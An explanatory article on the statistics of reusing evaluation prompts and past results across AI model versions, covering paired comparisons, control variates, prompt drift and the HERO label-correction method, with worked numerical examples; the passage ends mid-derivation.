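# Reusing evaluation prompts across model versions: when past results inform current estimates and when they mislead

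## Why evaluators run the same prompts on successive models

An evaluation measures how well, or how safely, an AI model does some kind of task. Evaluators give the model a set of prompts, such as questions or instructions, then score each output and average the scores. When developers release a new version, evaluators repeat the process, commonly with the same prompts or new ones from the same source. Over time, an organisation accumulates many old prompts, outputs and scores. Using them may make the estimate for the newest version more precise or may bias it, depending on what has changed since they were collected.

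*HERO* (Ruan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. An unnamed technology company evaluates models that turn a prompt into a three-dimensional digital object, and it wanted to know how often the objects have a certain defect. An older and a newer version of the model each generated objects from the same 532 prompts. For each object, three people drawn at random from a pool of ten answered yes or no to whether it had the defect. A trained expert judged a random tenth of the objects, and GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, gave a yes-or-no verdict on most of them. According to Ruan and colleagues, differences of a few percentage points in a defect rate like this determine which version a company ships.

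An evaluation round consists of running one model version on a set of prompts and scoring the outputs, so the company held two rounds. Evaluators draw the set from a prompt distribution, which is a population of prompts and their relative frequencies. This population may be real user traffic or a curated benchmark (a standard collection of test questions).

The target is the quantity that the evaluators want to estimate. For the company, this was the newer version's defect rate, as the expert would judge it, over the whole prompt distribution. The 532 prompts are only a sample, and a different 532 would have given a somewhat different figure. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) calls the population behind such a sample the "question universe". Occasionally the questions are the whole population. *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example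 of a driving test whose full list of questions is public and whose goal is for people to know that list. In most evaluations, people care about the ability behind the answers, so the error from sampling questions matters.

A gold label is a trusted expert judgement, and a silver label is a cheaper, noisier one from a crowd worker, a vendor's annotator or an AI judge. The company's target depends on gold labels, but the company had them for only a tenth of the objects, so it collected many silver ones.

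A covariate is any variable that evaluators record for each item and use to make an estimate more precise. Some covariates are prompt features, which evaluators can measure without running the model, such as the prompt's length, language, topic or word frequencies. Others depend on the model's output, such as the score GPT-5 gives that output. When evaluators rerun a prompt word for word on a new version of the model, its prompt features stay the same, but GPT-5's score may well change.

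### Three practices called "reusing prompts"

People use "running the same prompts" to describe three different practices. The company followed the most literal one and reran the identical texts. Evaluators can then compare the old and new scores prompt by prompt, and neither version can look better merely because it got an easier set. But the quirks of one sample carry over from round to round, and the texts may have leaked into the newer version's training data.

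An evaluator can also draw fresh prompts from the same source, such as this month's user requests instead of last month's. This reduces the risk of leakage but makes the scores harder to compare. Wang gives the example of a student who scores 50% on this year's exam and another who scored 60% on last year's. Even if both exams drew on the same pool of questions, last year's may have been easier. The ten-point gap would be stronger evidence that the second student is better if both had taken the same exam. The evaluator also has to assume that the source still supplies the same mix of prompts.

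Finally, an evaluator can reuse only the old scores, without rerunning the old prompts. Earlier rounds may show that long prompts produce more defects, or that a certain annotator misses half the defects the expert finds, and the evaluator can apply that knowledge to the new round. This works even when the two rounds share no prompts, but only if the old pattern still holds for the new version. A company can also combine these practices by rerunning identical prompts and, in the same analysis, using old gold labels to estimate how far to trust each annotator.

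### Trends, costs and labels

Evaluators reuse prompts partly to track progress over time. Epoch AI, a research organisation, maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index, an aggregate measure of what language models can do. OpenAI's GPT-4 led that index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The longest lead since then, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Such comparisons make sense only if scores from different years are on the same scale, and the most direct way to achieve that is to ask successive models the same questions.

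Reusing prompts also saves work. Someone has to write the prompts, and for many tasks someone also has to write the answers. For a mathematics problem with a known solution or a programming task with automatic tests, evaluators do this work once and can then grade every later version with the same answer key or tests. For open-ended outputs, someone has to judge each version again, because an expert's verdict on the old version's output does not apply to the new version's, even when the prompt is the same. The company can still use what it learned about its prompts and annotators, but this helps only indirectly.

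Indirect knowledge can still save money if it reduces the variance of the new estimate. The variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of labelled items, so halving it by other means has the same effect as doubling the sample. Ruan and colleagues note that an evaluation that used to need 1,000 labelled items would then reach the same precision with 500.

### Why the same prompts give a smaller error

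The remaining reason is statistical. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) criticised reporting the highest-scoring model as the best without checking whether its lead could be due to chance. One remedy listed in Anthropic's summary of the paper is to compare two models question by question.

Suppose an old version A and a new version B answer the same $n$ prompts, which the evaluator drew independently from the prompt distribution. Write $A_i$ and $B_i$ for their scores on prompt $i$, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The estimated improvement is the average of the differences $B_i - A_i$. The variance of an average of $n$ independent terms is the variance of one term divided by $n$, and the variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances less twice the covariance. Hence

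$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{B}-\bar{A}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)}{n}.$$

The square root of this quantity is the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance. The covariance term is zero if the versions answer two separate sets of $n$ prompts, but it is usually positive if they answer the same set, because a prompt that is hard for one version tends to be hard for the other. Subtracting one score from the other cancels that shared difficulty.

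If an old version gets 80% of 1,000 prompts right and a new one gets 82%, their per-prompt scores have variances of 0.16 and 0.1476, since a score of 0 or 1 with mean $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$. With separate sets of 1,000 prompts, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{0.3076/1000}$, or about 1.75 percentage points. When both versions answer the same prompts and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the covariance is 0.5 × 0.400 × 0.384, about 0.077, and the standard error falls to $\sqrt{0.1539/1000}$, about 1.24 points.

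The same example in numbers of prompts shows where the gain comes from:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 733 | 67 |
| Old version wrong | 87 | 113 |

The two versions perform equally well on 846 of the 1,000 prompts, so the difference between them comes entirely from the other 154. The new version does better on 87 of those and the old version on 67.

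That split is too even to be conclusive. By the usual convention, a difference should exceed 1.96 standard errors before it is treated as more than chance. The threshold here is 2.4 points with shared prompts and 3.4 with separate ones, and the observed gain is 2. For a two-point gain to exceed the threshold, the evaluator would need about 1,480 shared prompts, or about 2,950 in each of two separate sets. Pairing roughly halves the number of prompts each model must answer, but that is still more than many evaluations can run.

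The standard error in this example depends heavily on the assumed correlation of 0.5. Anthropic reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for the question scores of frontier models on popular evaluations. The standard error would be 1.47 points at a correlation of 0.3 and 0.96 points at 0.7.

Pairing makes the estimated difference between the versions more precise, but not the estimated score of either one. The new version's 82% has a standard error of 1.21 points whether or not anyone ran the old version on the same prompts. If the sample happens to be easy, both scores will be too high, and subtracting one from the other hides the error without correcting either score. Past data can also improve the estimate of a single version's score, but only with an additional method such as a control variate, a covariate whose average over the whole prompt distribution the evaluator already knows well.

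### Measured noise in paired comparisons

Wang, a researcher at Meta, measured how strongly real models resemble each other on individual questions, using millions of question-level results from public leaderboards and controlled experiments. He computed the paired error for all pairs of models on each test and separated two sources of chance. Data noise comes from which questions were drawn. Prediction noise comes from the model, which may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. The total variance is the sum of the two variances.

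On tests that mark answers right or wrong, the total variance of the difference between two models was usually close to $p(1-p)$, the variance of a single model's score. If the two models have equal variances, a correlation of 0.5 would produce this result, so the worked example is near the middle of the observed range. The paper's accompanying results page, also called *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals*, has February 2026 figures for 150 models on each of two sets of software-engineering tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, the standard error was 2.2 points for one model and 1.9 for a paired difference. Testing each model on a separate set of that size would have given about 3.1 for the difference. On SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 tasks, the figures were 1.6 and 1.5, against about 2.3 for separate sets.

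Pairing removes the noise caused by shared question difficulty, but not prediction noise, because two models' random errors on the same question are independent. Having each model answer every question several times and averaging the results reduces prediction noise. Wang calculates the effect for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them. With separate sets of problems and one answer per problem, the standard error of the difference is 6 points. Either pairing or averaging alone reduces it to 4. Using both reduces it to between 1 and 2 points, which lowers the smallest detectable difference from 12 points to between 2 and 4.

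The combination does so well because prediction noise is usually the larger part of what remains after pairing. It was about twice the data noise on MATH500, a mathematics test for which he had 1,000 answers per question. In another experiment, he used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same checkpoint (a saved state of the model). With pairing and one answer per task, one run led by 1.7 standard errors, short of the 1.96 threshold. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised the lead to 3.5 standard errors. An organisation that kept only one answer per prompt from an old round will therefore get a less precise comparison than if it had kept several.

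Wang's results all come from tests with right and wrong answers, so they may not carry over to defect ratings or human preferences. He found that when models do little better than guess on a multiple-choice test, their errors look closer to independent and pairing helps less. He also did not correct for clusters of related questions, such as several about one passage. Anthropic reports that accounting for clusters more than triples the standard error on some popular evaluations. User prompts may well come in clusters too, since one person often sends many similar requests.

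A smaller standard error also need not change any conclusion. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small open models on 1,497 shared questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects. Their scores ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Pairing the models' answers by question cut the standard error of a difference from about 1.6 points to 1.28, but the number of statistically significant differences was five out of fifteen both with and without pairing. Pairing could have changed the result only for a gap of roughly 2.5 to 3.2 points, and none of the fifteen gaps was clearly in that range. A joint test of all six models did give much stronger evidence of a difference with pairing, as the probability of so large a spread arising by chance fell from 0.013 to about 0.0005.

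The number of comparisons mattered more. After Mandujano Reyes corrected for testing fifteen pairs at once, only three of the five differences remained significant. The same problem arises when evaluators keep a long series of versions and compare each with every other. In his simulation of four equally good models on 400 shared questions, uncorrected tests produced at least one false difference in 19% of runs, although each test had an error rate of 5%.

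The correlation between two models' scores depends on which models are compared. Wang attributes it to developers training their models on similar data with similar methods, and he expects pairing to help more when the models are closely related. Successive versions of one model often are, but if a developer overhauls the training, the new version may fail on different prompts from its predecessor. The paired formula accounts for this because the evaluator computes the covariance from the current scores, so a weaker correlation produces a wider margin of error. An estimate that takes its pattern from old scores alone does not adjust for the change.

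Using past results to inform current estimates can go wrong in two ways. One is prompt drift, where the distribution of prompt features changes between rounds, as when users start asking for more vehicles and fewer buildings. The other is relationship change, where prompts with the same features have a different expected outcome because the new version handles vehicles differently or the people scoring the objects have changed their standard.

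## What must stay the same for past data to help

When prompt drift and relationship change both happen between two rounds, the average score combines their effects. Suppose an organisation sorts its users' prompts into short and long and records how often each version succeeds on each kind, with both rounds large enough that chance hardly matters.

| | Share of prompts, old round | Share of prompts, new round | Success, old version | Success, new version |
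|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 70% | 50% | 90% | 92% |
| Long prompts | 30% | 50% | 50% | 60% |

The old version's average was 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 50, or 78%. The new version's average is 0.5 × 92 + 0.5 × 60, or 76%. The new version does better on short prompts and much better on long ones, but its average is lower because users now send more long prompts, on which both versions often fail. Comparing only the averages would wrongly suggest that the model had got worse.

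A hypothetical average separates the two changes. On the new mix of prompts, the old version would have succeeded 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 50, or 70%, of the time. So the change in the mix accounts for a fall from 78% to 70%, or −8 points, and the change in the relationship accounts for a rise from 70% to 76%, or +6 points. In general, let $p_g$ and $q_g$ be the old and new shares of prompts in group $g$, and let $s_g$ and $t_g$ be the old and new success rates in that group. Then

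$$\sum_g q_g t_g-\sum_g p_g s_g=\underbrace{\sum_g (q_g-p_g)\,s_g}_{\text{prompt drift}}+\underbrace{\sum_g q_g\,(t_g-s_g)}_{\text{relationship change}}.$$

Social scientists call this the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition and use it to study, for example, the wage gap between men and women. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) gives the formula in the same order, with the mix effect calculated under the old relationship and the relationship effect calculated under the new mix.

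The split depends on which change is counted first. On the old mix, the new version would have succeeded 82.4% of the time, so we could equally attribute +4.4 points to the relationship and −6.4 to the mix. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) compares the old and new relationships on a third mix, common to both. If that mix is 60/40, the relationship contributes +5.2 points and the change in mix −7.2. All three splits add up to −2, and none is uniquely correct.

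In this example the splits at least agree on the signs, but Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) found real data in which they do not. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, they compared the hospital death rates of men and women in 139 subsets of a dataset on intensive-care patients. With linear regression, switching the reference group reversed the sign of at least one component in 27 subsets, though the reversal was statistically significant at the 5% level in only two. With TabPFN, a pretrained transformer that predicts outcomes from tables, there were 76 reversals, 19 of them significant. They recommend always reporting both directions.

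The same thing could happen with two versions of a model. If the new version succeeded on 70% of short prompts and 80% of long ones, the shift towards long prompts would lower the overall success rate by 8 points at the old version's rates but raise it by 2 points at the new version's.

What counts as a relationship change also depends on which features the organisation records. Suppose half of the old long prompts asked for summaries, with a 70% success rate, and half asked for code, with a 30% success rate, giving an average of 50%. If three quarters of the new long prompts ask for summaries, the average rises to 60% even if the model has not changed. An organisation that records only length would classify this as a relationship change, while one that also records the task would classify it as prompt drift.

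These distinctions determine how an organisation can use its past data. It can rerun part of an old archive, which requires nothing to have stayed the same. It can collect fresh prompts and compare their features with those of earlier prompts, which requires the average feature to have stayed the same. Or it can apply the old success rates to new prompts without labelling any new outputs, which requires the relationship to have stayed the same.

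### Rerunning a random part of an archive

Suppose an organisation has an archive of $N$ prompts and the old version's score on each. Scoring the new version on all $N$ would be expensive, so an evaluator draws $n$ of them at random to estimate the new version's average score over the whole archive. The plain estimate is the new version's average score over the sample, $\bar Y$.

The evaluator also knows the old version's average over the sample, $\bar X$, and over the archive, $m$. If the old version did better on the sample than on the archive, the sample is probably a little easy, and the new version's score on it is probably a little high. The control-variate estimate corrects for this:

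$$\hat\theta=\bar Y-c\,(\bar X-m).$$

The coefficient $c$ sets the size of the correction. Its best value is the covariance of the two versions' scores divided by the variance of the old version's scores, which equals their correlation when the two variances are equal. If the old version succeeded on 80% of the archive but 82% of the sample, and the new version succeeded on 81% of the sample, then with $c$ = 0.6 the estimate for the new version is 81 − 0.6 × (82 − 80), or 79.8%.

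This correction does not require anything to have stayed the same. Because the evaluator drew the sample at random, $\bar X$ equals $m$ on average over all possible draws, so the correction is zero on average however much the new version differs from the old, and even if the annotators have changed their standard since the old round. The old scores only help to tell easy prompts from hard ones, and any number recorded for all $N$ prompts could be used instead. The guarantee depends on the random draw and would be lost if someone picked prompts because the old version had failed on them.

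With outcome variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$ between the two versions' scores, the standard error is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat\theta)=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)(1-\rho^2)}.$$

The factor $1-n/N$ appears because the archive is finite. Each prompt the evaluator scores leaves one fewer unknown score, and once $n$ reaches $N$, no sampling error remains. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) derives an almost identical factor by treating the table of scores as fixed, so the only randomness is in which prompts are chosen for the subset.

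Suppose an evaluator samples 500 prompts from an archive of 5,000, and the model's success rate is 80% (an outcome variance of 0.16). Without the old scores, the standard error is 1.70 percentage points. If the old and new scores have a correlation of 0.6, using the old scores multiplies the standard error by $\sqrt{1-0.36}$, or 0.8, which reduces it to 1.36 points. Without them, the evaluator would have to score about 740 prompts to get the same precision.

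Anthropic reported correlations from 0.3 to 0.7 for frontier models. The standard error would be 1.62 points at 0.3 and 1.21 points at 0.7. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends reporting the correlation between two systems' item-level scores alongside their average difference. An organisation that does so can estimate how much its archive would save before it pays for new labels.

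Setting $c$ to 1 estimates the new version's score as the old version's archive average plus the paired difference between the versions on the sample. This uses the paired comparison from the previous section. The standard error here would be 1.52 points, lower than if we ignored the old scores but higher than with $c$ = 0.6.

A coefficient fixed in advance can also make the estimate less precise. If the evaluator keeps $c$ = 0.6 from an earlier pair of versions but the new correlation is only 0.2, the standard error rises from 1.70 to 1.80 points. With equal variances, the correction increases the standard error whenever the correlation is below half of $c$. Estimating $c$ from the current sample largely avoids this problem but introduces a small bias that shrinks as the sample grows.

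In two more elaborate methods, too, past data affect how precise the estimate is, while sampling current outputs protects it from bias. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (2026) predicts a model's missing scores and then corrects the prediction with scores from a random sample. The estimate remains unbiased even if the predictions are uninformative, but its variance can increase. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) starts from a statistical model fitted to earlier AI models and corrects it with current labels, noting that the fitted model may be inaccurate as AI models evolve.

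### An archive and current use

That protection applies only to the average over the archive. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* is deliberately limited to this average, because curated question sets often include adversarial and unusual cases and need not represent any wider population. The archive average may be the wrong target for an organisation that wants to know how its users will fare.

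*New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses separate terms for the two targets. Benchmark accuracy is a model's accuracy on the fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is its accuracy across the population of questions they represent. In a comparison of 22 language models on three benchmarks, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

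If the archive of 5,000 prompts was itself a random sample from a stable source, estimating the average over that source instead of over the archive adds little error. The added variance is 0.16/5,000, which raises the standard error from 1.36 to 1.47 points. A larger archive would make this increase smaller.

A larger archive would not help if the mix of prompts users send has changed. Suppose the archive has the old mix of 70% short and 30% long prompts. On that mix, the true average is 78% for the old version and 82.4% for the new one, so a good estimate will show an improvement of about 4.4 points. Users now send a 50/50 mix, on which the new version succeeds 76% of the time. The archive estimate, though correct for the old mix, is 6.4 points too high for current use.

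If the organisation knows the current mix, it can recover the 76% by reweighting the results so that short and long prompts each count for half. But this works only if the archive's long prompts resemble the long prompts users send now. If users have moved from summaries to code, reweighting by length won't correct for that change. Reweighting also can't undo leakage, which may raise the new version's score on the archive but not on fresh prompts.

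### From simulation to online experiments

Control variates come from Monte Carlo simulation, in which analysts estimate a quantity by averaging many random draws. For example, an analyst who simulates the price of a complicated financial option can use the same draws to price a simpler option whose exact price is known. The error on the simple option indicates the likely error on the complicated one. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) traces this history and applies the technique to estimating how often one language model beats another in head-to-head comparisons.

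The use of past data instead of known prices came with online experiments, in which a company shows different versions of a product to different users. *Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2013) covers experiments like those run at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, where differences of a fraction of a percent can matter commercially. Users differ a great deal, and much of that difference already shows in their behavior before the experiment. If the users who see the new version happened to be more active beforehand, part of their higher activity during the experiment is probably not due to the new version.

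With $Y$ for activity during the experiment and $X$ for activity before it, the adjusted effect is

$$(\bar Y_{\text{new}}-\bar Y_{\text{old}})-c\,(\bar X_{\text{new}}-\bar X_{\text{old}}).$$

This has the same form as the archive estimate and is safe for a similar reason. Random assignment makes the two groups' earlier activity equal on average, even if users now behave quite differently from before. Nobody assigns prompts at random to last year's and this year's evaluation rounds, so an evaluator who compares fresh prompts with old ones has to assume the equality that Deng and colleagues could get from random assignment.

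### Anchoring fresh prompts to a past average

Suppose an evaluator collects $n$ fresh prompts, runs the new version on them and scores the outputs. The organisation also has $N$ older prompts. For each prompt in both sets, the evaluator can measure a feature $X$, such as length. The adjusted estimate is the current average outcome minus $c$ times the gap between the current and historical feature averages:

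$$\hat\theta=\bar Y-c\,(\bar X_{\text{now}}-\bar X_{\text{past}}).$$

If long prompts are harder and the current sample happens to contain too many of them, the adjustment raises the estimate. The evaluator can take $c$ from the current outcomes, so the adjustment still works if the relationship between length and success has changed completely. It doesn't use old scores, so an organisation that kept its prompts but lost every label could still make it. The feature's mean must be the same in the two populations of prompts.

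To find the gain, assume that the two samples are independent and that the feature has the same variance, $\tau^2$, in both. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the outcome and $\rho$ its correlation with the feature, and set $c$ to the slope of the outcome on the feature, $\rho\sigma/\tau$. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)&=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}-\frac{2c\rho\sigma\tau}{n}+c^2\tau^2\left(\frac1n+\frac1N\right)\\
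&=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1-\rho^2\left(1-\frac nN\right)\right].
\end{aligned}$$

The adjustment therefore removes a fraction $\rho^2(1-n/N)$ of the variance. This fraction approaches $\rho^2$ as the historical sample grows. With 300 current and 800 historical prompts, the sizes Ruan and colleagues used in one simulation, it is 62.5% of $\rho^2$. If the two samples are the same size, the adjustment removes none of the variance, because the historical average is as noisy as the current one.

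Now suppose the feature's mean has moved by $d$ standard deviations since the old round. The gap between the two averages no longer comes only from chance, and the adjustment introduces a bias of size $c\,d\,\tau$, which equals $\rho\sigma d$. An estimate's mean squared error is its variance plus its squared bias, so the adjustment does more harm than good once

$$\rho^2\sigma^2d^2>\rho^2\sigma^2\left(\frac1n-\frac1N\right),\qquad\text{or}\qquad |d|>\sqrt{\frac1n-\frac1N}.$$

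The break-even shift doesn't depend on the correlation, because a more informative feature increases the benefit and the bias in the same proportion. With 300 current and 800 historical prompts, it is 0.046 standard deviations.

The limit allows very little drift. If 30% of the old prompts were long, one standard deviation is about 46 percentage points, and the limit corresponds to a rise from 30% to roughly 32%. The table gives the consequences for an outcome variance of 0.16 and a correlation of 0.6. Its last column is the root mean squared error, which would be 2.31 points in every row without any adjustment.

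| Shift in the feature's mean (standard deviations) | Bias (points) | Total error with adjustment (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.03 |
| 0.046 | 1.1 | 2.31 |
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 5.2 |

The evaluator can gain at most about 0.3 points here, while a shift of a fifth of a standard deviation more than doubles the error. A weaker correlation would shrink both the gain and the loss without moving the break-even point.

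The two samples may not reveal a shift of this size either. The observed gap between the two feature averages has a standard error of $\sqrt{1/n+1/N}$ standard deviations, or 0.068, which is larger than the break-even shift. A significance test would reliably detect only a shift several times the break-even size, so finding no significant drift is weak evidence that the adjustment is safe. Collecting more data in the same proportions does not change this, because the break-even shift shrinks along with the standard error. With 3,000 current and 8,000 historical prompts, the break-even shift is 0.014.

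In the two-group example, the shift is far beyond the limit. The share of long prompts rose from 30% to 50%, and the new version's success rate is 32 points lower on long prompts than on short ones. Apart from sampling error, the adjusted estimate is 76 + 32 × 0.2, or 82.4%. This is the new version's average on last year's mix, the same figure that the archive gave. It would be useful for comparing the versions on a fixed mix, but as an estimate of current success it is 6.4 points too high. If the mix had stayed at 50/50, the adjustment would have lowered the standard error only from 2.47 to 2.36 points with 300 current and 800 historical prompts.

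### How far the break-even rule applies

The rule assumes that the target is the average over current prompts, that the samples are independent, that variances are equal and that the coefficient is known. In practice the evaluator must estimate the coefficient, which reduces precision somewhat. With 300 prompts, the effect is negligible for one feature, but using 30 features would increase the remaining variance by about a tenth. When an evaluator uses several features, the limit applies to their combined prediction of the outcome, so a shift in one feature may offset or add to a shift in another.

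A smaller coefficient gives some protection. Multiplying the slope by $N/(n+N)$ accounts for the noise in the historical average, so it minimises the variance when there is no drift. It also raises the break-even shift to $\sqrt{1/n+1/N}$, but this is still only 0.068 for 300 and 800 prompts.

It is often better to calculate the average from current traffic. An organisation that labels 300 of this month's prompts may have thousands more without labels, and measuring their length takes almost no effort. If the 300 are a random sample of this month's prompts, their average length differs from the month's average only by chance, as in the archive case. Using the historical average is worth the risk mainly when the organisation cannot get many current prompts or has good reason to think the source is stable.

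Rerunning identical prompts removes the drift, but it also makes the correction useless. The prompt features are the same in both rounds, so $\bar X_{\text{now}}$ equals $\bar X_{\text{past}}$ exactly and the correction is $c \times 0 = 0$, even if the 532 prompts are unusually easy. A prompt feature can help only when the evaluator knows its average over a larger or different set, such as an archive from which the 532 prompts came.

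A score given to the output avoids this, and Ruan and colleagues used GPT-5's verdicts as the covariate for the defect data. But the mean of such a score must also be equal in both rounds, and a better model will probably change it. Suppose an AI judge reports defects in 30% of the old version's outputs and 24% of the new version's. With $c$ = 0.5, the adjustment adds three points to the new version's estimated defect rate, which hides part of the improvement if the drop is real.

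### Applying old success rates to new prompts

The easiest way to use past results requires no current labels. The evaluator groups the new prompts by their features and assigns each one the old success rate for its group. In the two-group example, the average is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%. The new version's actual rate is 76%, so the estimate is 6 percentage points too low.

That error equals the relationship change from the decomposition. The method correctly accounted for the drift from 70/30 to 50/50 but could not detect that the model had improved. More old labels would make the 70% estimate more precise but would not correct the error. Ignoring the old data and labelling a random sample of 51 current prompts would give a standard error of about 6 points, so a modest current sample can give a more accurate estimate than an unlimited amount of old data.

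Developers release a new version to change how well it handles the same prompts, so assuming an unchanged relationship comes close to assuming that the release achieved nothing. The assumption makes sense for questions about the old version. Managers who want to know why success fell from 78% to 76% can see from the 70% that keeping the old version would have been worse. The assumption can also make sense for relationships that do not depend on the model, such as an annotator's tendency to miss defects, and HERO relies on that kind of stability.

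An evaluator can reuse part of the information in past results by assuming that the relative difficulty of prompts stays the same while the model's overall ability changes. This is the idea behind item response theory, which estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, a gain in ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every question. Suppose the evaluator labels only short prompts and sees success rise from 90% to 92%. The odds have gone from 9 to 11.5, a factor of about 1.28. Applying that factor to long prompts raises their predicted success rate from 50% to 56%, and the predicted average on the new mix is 74%. The error falls from 6 points to 2. The remaining error arises because the new version improved more on long prompts than the Rasch model allows.

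*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) uses such a model for an AI agent that its developers keep changing. One of its estimators combines the agent's score on a subset of questions with a reconstruction of the whole benchmark from past difficulty estimates. It gives more weight to the subset score when the reconstruction's squared error is large relative to the subset score's variance. This is the same comparison of bias and variance that produced the break-even shift. Measuring the reconstruction's error for the newest agent would require running the full benchmark, so the method estimates it from earlier runs that were left out of the fitting. The weight therefore suits a new version that departs from the old pattern about as much as earlier versions did, but after a larger change the method may give the reconstruction too much weight.

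## HERO: a method tested in simulation and on company data

Ruan and colleagues designed HERO, short for History Enhanced RObust model evaluation, for organisations that have expert labels from an earlier round but only silver labels for the current one. Step 1 learns from the earlier round how often each labeler agrees with the expert, then uses those rates to correct the labelers' verdicts on the new outputs, so it relies on the rates having stayed the same. Step 2 adjusts the result with a covariate whose average comes from the earlier round, which requires that average to have stayed the same.

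### Step 1: correcting each labeler's errors

A labeler's sensitivity, $\alpha$, is the probability of answering yes when the expert would say yes. Specificity, $\beta$, is the probability of answering no when the expert would say no. Suppose a labeler has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 90%, and 20% of the objects are defective. The labeler will answer yes for half of the defective objects and a tenth of the sound ones, which is 0.5 × 20 + 0.1 × 80, or 18% of all objects. To get from the share of yes answers, $q$, back to the true defect rate, $\mu$, we solve $q=\alpha\mu+(1-\beta)(1-\mu)$:

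$$\mu=\frac{q+\beta-1}{\alpha+\beta-1}.$$

In the example this is 0.08/0.4, or 20%. The formula, called the Rogan-Gladen estimator, comes from epidemiology. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies its use with AI judges. The denominator, Youden's index $J$, is 1 for a labeler who always matches the expert and 0 for one whose answers are unrelated to the truth.

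HERO extends this to several labelers with different error rates. Let $Z_{ij}$ be 1 if labeler $j$ answered yes for object $i$ and 0 if the answer was no. The probability of all the verdicts on object $i$ is $\ell_i(1)$ if the object is defective and $\ell_i(0)$ if it is sound:

$$\ell_i(1)=\prod_j \alpha_j^{Z_{ij}}(1-\alpha_j)^{1-Z_{ij}},\qquad \ell_i(0)=\prod_j (1-\beta_j)^{Z_{ij}}\beta_j^{1-Z_{ij}}.$$

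The products run over the labelers who judged that object, so HERO still works if only some of the earlier labelers take part in the new round. Step 1 on its own, which Ruan and colleagues call HERO-1, picks the defect rate that makes the current verdicts most probable:

$$\hat\mu=\arg\max_\mu\sum_i\log\left[\mu\,\ell_i(1)+(1-\mu)\,\ell_i(0)\right].$$

At that maximum, $\mu$ equals the average probability, over all objects, that an object is defective given its verdicts.

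Suppose three labelers judge 1,000 objects, of which 200 are defective. All three have a specificity of 90%, but labeler A has a sensitivity of 90%, while B and C each have a sensitivity of 50%. The table gives the expected verdicts and the results HERO-1 produces from them.

| A's verdict | Yes votes from B and C | Objects | Majority verdict | Probability of a defect | Expected defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
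| Yes | 2 | 46 | Yes | 98% | 45 |
| Yes | 1 | 104 | Yes | 86% | 90 |
| Yes | 0 | 110 | No | 41% | 45 |
| No | 2 | 12 | Yes | 41% | 5 |
| No | 1 | 140 | No | 7% | 10 |
| No | 0 | 588 | No | 1% | 5 |

Majority vote finds 162 defects, or 16.2%, because B and C often outvote A when A is right. HERO-1 adds up the probabilities and gets 200, or 20%. Its standard error is about 1.6 points, compared with 1.3 if the expert had judged all 1,000 objects. With these labelers, three silver labels per object are as precise as about 640 expert labels, provided the organisation knows the sensitivities and specificities exactly.

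### Learning the error rates from an earlier round

The organisation has to estimate those error rates. It can count how often each labeler agreed with the expert in the earlier round, but these counts can be very small. In the company's defect data, the expert judged about 53 of the older version's 532 objects, and three of the ten labelers judged each object. Each labeler therefore judged about 16 of the same objects as the expert. If a quarter of those were defective, each labeler's sensitivity would be estimated from about four objects.

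HERO also uses expectation-maximisation to learn from the old objects that the expert never saw. It starts with the error rates from the simple counts and uses them to calculate the probability that each of these objects is defective. It then re-estimates every labeler's error rates, treating an object with a 41% probability of a defect as 41% defective and 59% sound. It repeats both steps until the fit stops improving, keeping the expert's verdicts fixed throughout.

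Those few expert verdicts matter because silver labels alone fit just as well if we swap the meanings of "defective" and "sound" and change the error rates to match. Ruan and colleagues prove that the procedure is not guaranteed to find the true error rates without expert labels, and that with them its error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of historical objects.

The proof assumes that the organisation chose at random which objects the expert and the labelers would judge. It also assumes that labelers err independently, given whether the object is defective. The second assumption could fail if some defects are faint, because several labelers would then miss the same ones and HERO would treat their agreement as strong evidence that the objects are sound.

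Each labeler's sensitivity and specificity must be the same in both rounds, but the defect rate can differ, which allows the company to measure an improvement.

### Step 2: anchoring the estimate to a past average

The second step works with the slope of the function that Step 1 maximises. Let $r_i=\ell_i(1)/\ell_i(0)$, which is how many times more probable the verdicts on object $i$ are if it is defective than if it is sound. The object then contributes this score to the slope:

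$$\psi_i(\mu)=\frac{r_i-1}{1+\mu\,(r_i-1)}.$$

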